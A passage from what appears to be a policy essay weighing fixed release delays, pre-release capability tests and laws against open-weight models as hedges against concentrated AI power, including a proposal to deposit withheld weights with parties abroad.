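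An open model that lagged the frontier would be a poor counterweight to whoever held the frontier. An opposition party or a small country relying on it would face an opponent with models eight times as capable, or more than 13 times if the developer had used its model privately for three months before launch.

In the earlier examples, the delay would give software companies time to finish their repairs before the open model came out, but the vaccine programme would still leave people exposed for two years. A fixed delay is therefore reasonable for hacking risks, while biological risks require a test that the model must pass before release, with no guaranteed date. Neither rule would bind Chinese developers without Beijing's agreement.

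Allowing release after a passed test has a different weakness, because somebody has to set the pass mark. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, because they share no standard. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends more cautious thresholds for open models, since their developers can't add protection after release. Developers might also train a model to do well on a test they had seen. MINT Research quotes Google DeepMind researchers describing an arrangement that avoids this, in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". But until developers have safeguards that survive release, a strict test could keep the most capable open models off the market for years, which would weaken the hedge against concentrated power more than a fixed delay would.

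### Laws can be repealed, but weights remain

Supporters of open weights can object that every institution on the list depends on people who may be bribed, intimidated or replaced. President Biden's 2023 order on AI introduced reporting requirements for advanced developers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but anyone who downloaded an open model while it was in force can still run that model.

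An institution can also fail while the law stays in force. The FRONTIER Act would put an under secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce in charge of enforcement. thezvi warns that if this official had no interest in enforcing the act, nobody else could, because it would permanently override state laws.

According to *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026), Amodei's answer is that institutions such as courts also disperse power. He also supports a standards body of the kind Hassabis proposed. OpenAI's restructuring shows what law can do. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed it only after securing 20 concessions (Not For Private Gain, 2026). For instance, directors must consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security, a requirement that open models could not have imposed on OpenAI's board, however many people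 downloaded them.

Laws and open weights can both protect against concentrated power, but they fail in different ways. A law can be fully effective until someone repeals or ignores it, while downloaded models can't disappear overnight but fall further behind every month without new releases. A government that restricted open weights because it trusted its institutions would be relying on the protection that can fail suddenly.

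Legislators could reduce this risk by making the restriction lapse automatically if evaluators lost their access, courts lost their power of review or the public service closed. Closed developers that benefited from the restriction would then have a reason to defend those institutions. To make the threat of a lapse credible, developers could deposit the weights they had held back with independent parties in several countries, who would publish the less dangerous ones if the restriction lapsed. A determined government might repeal the whole arrangement at once, but it would have much more trouble seizing copies held abroad.
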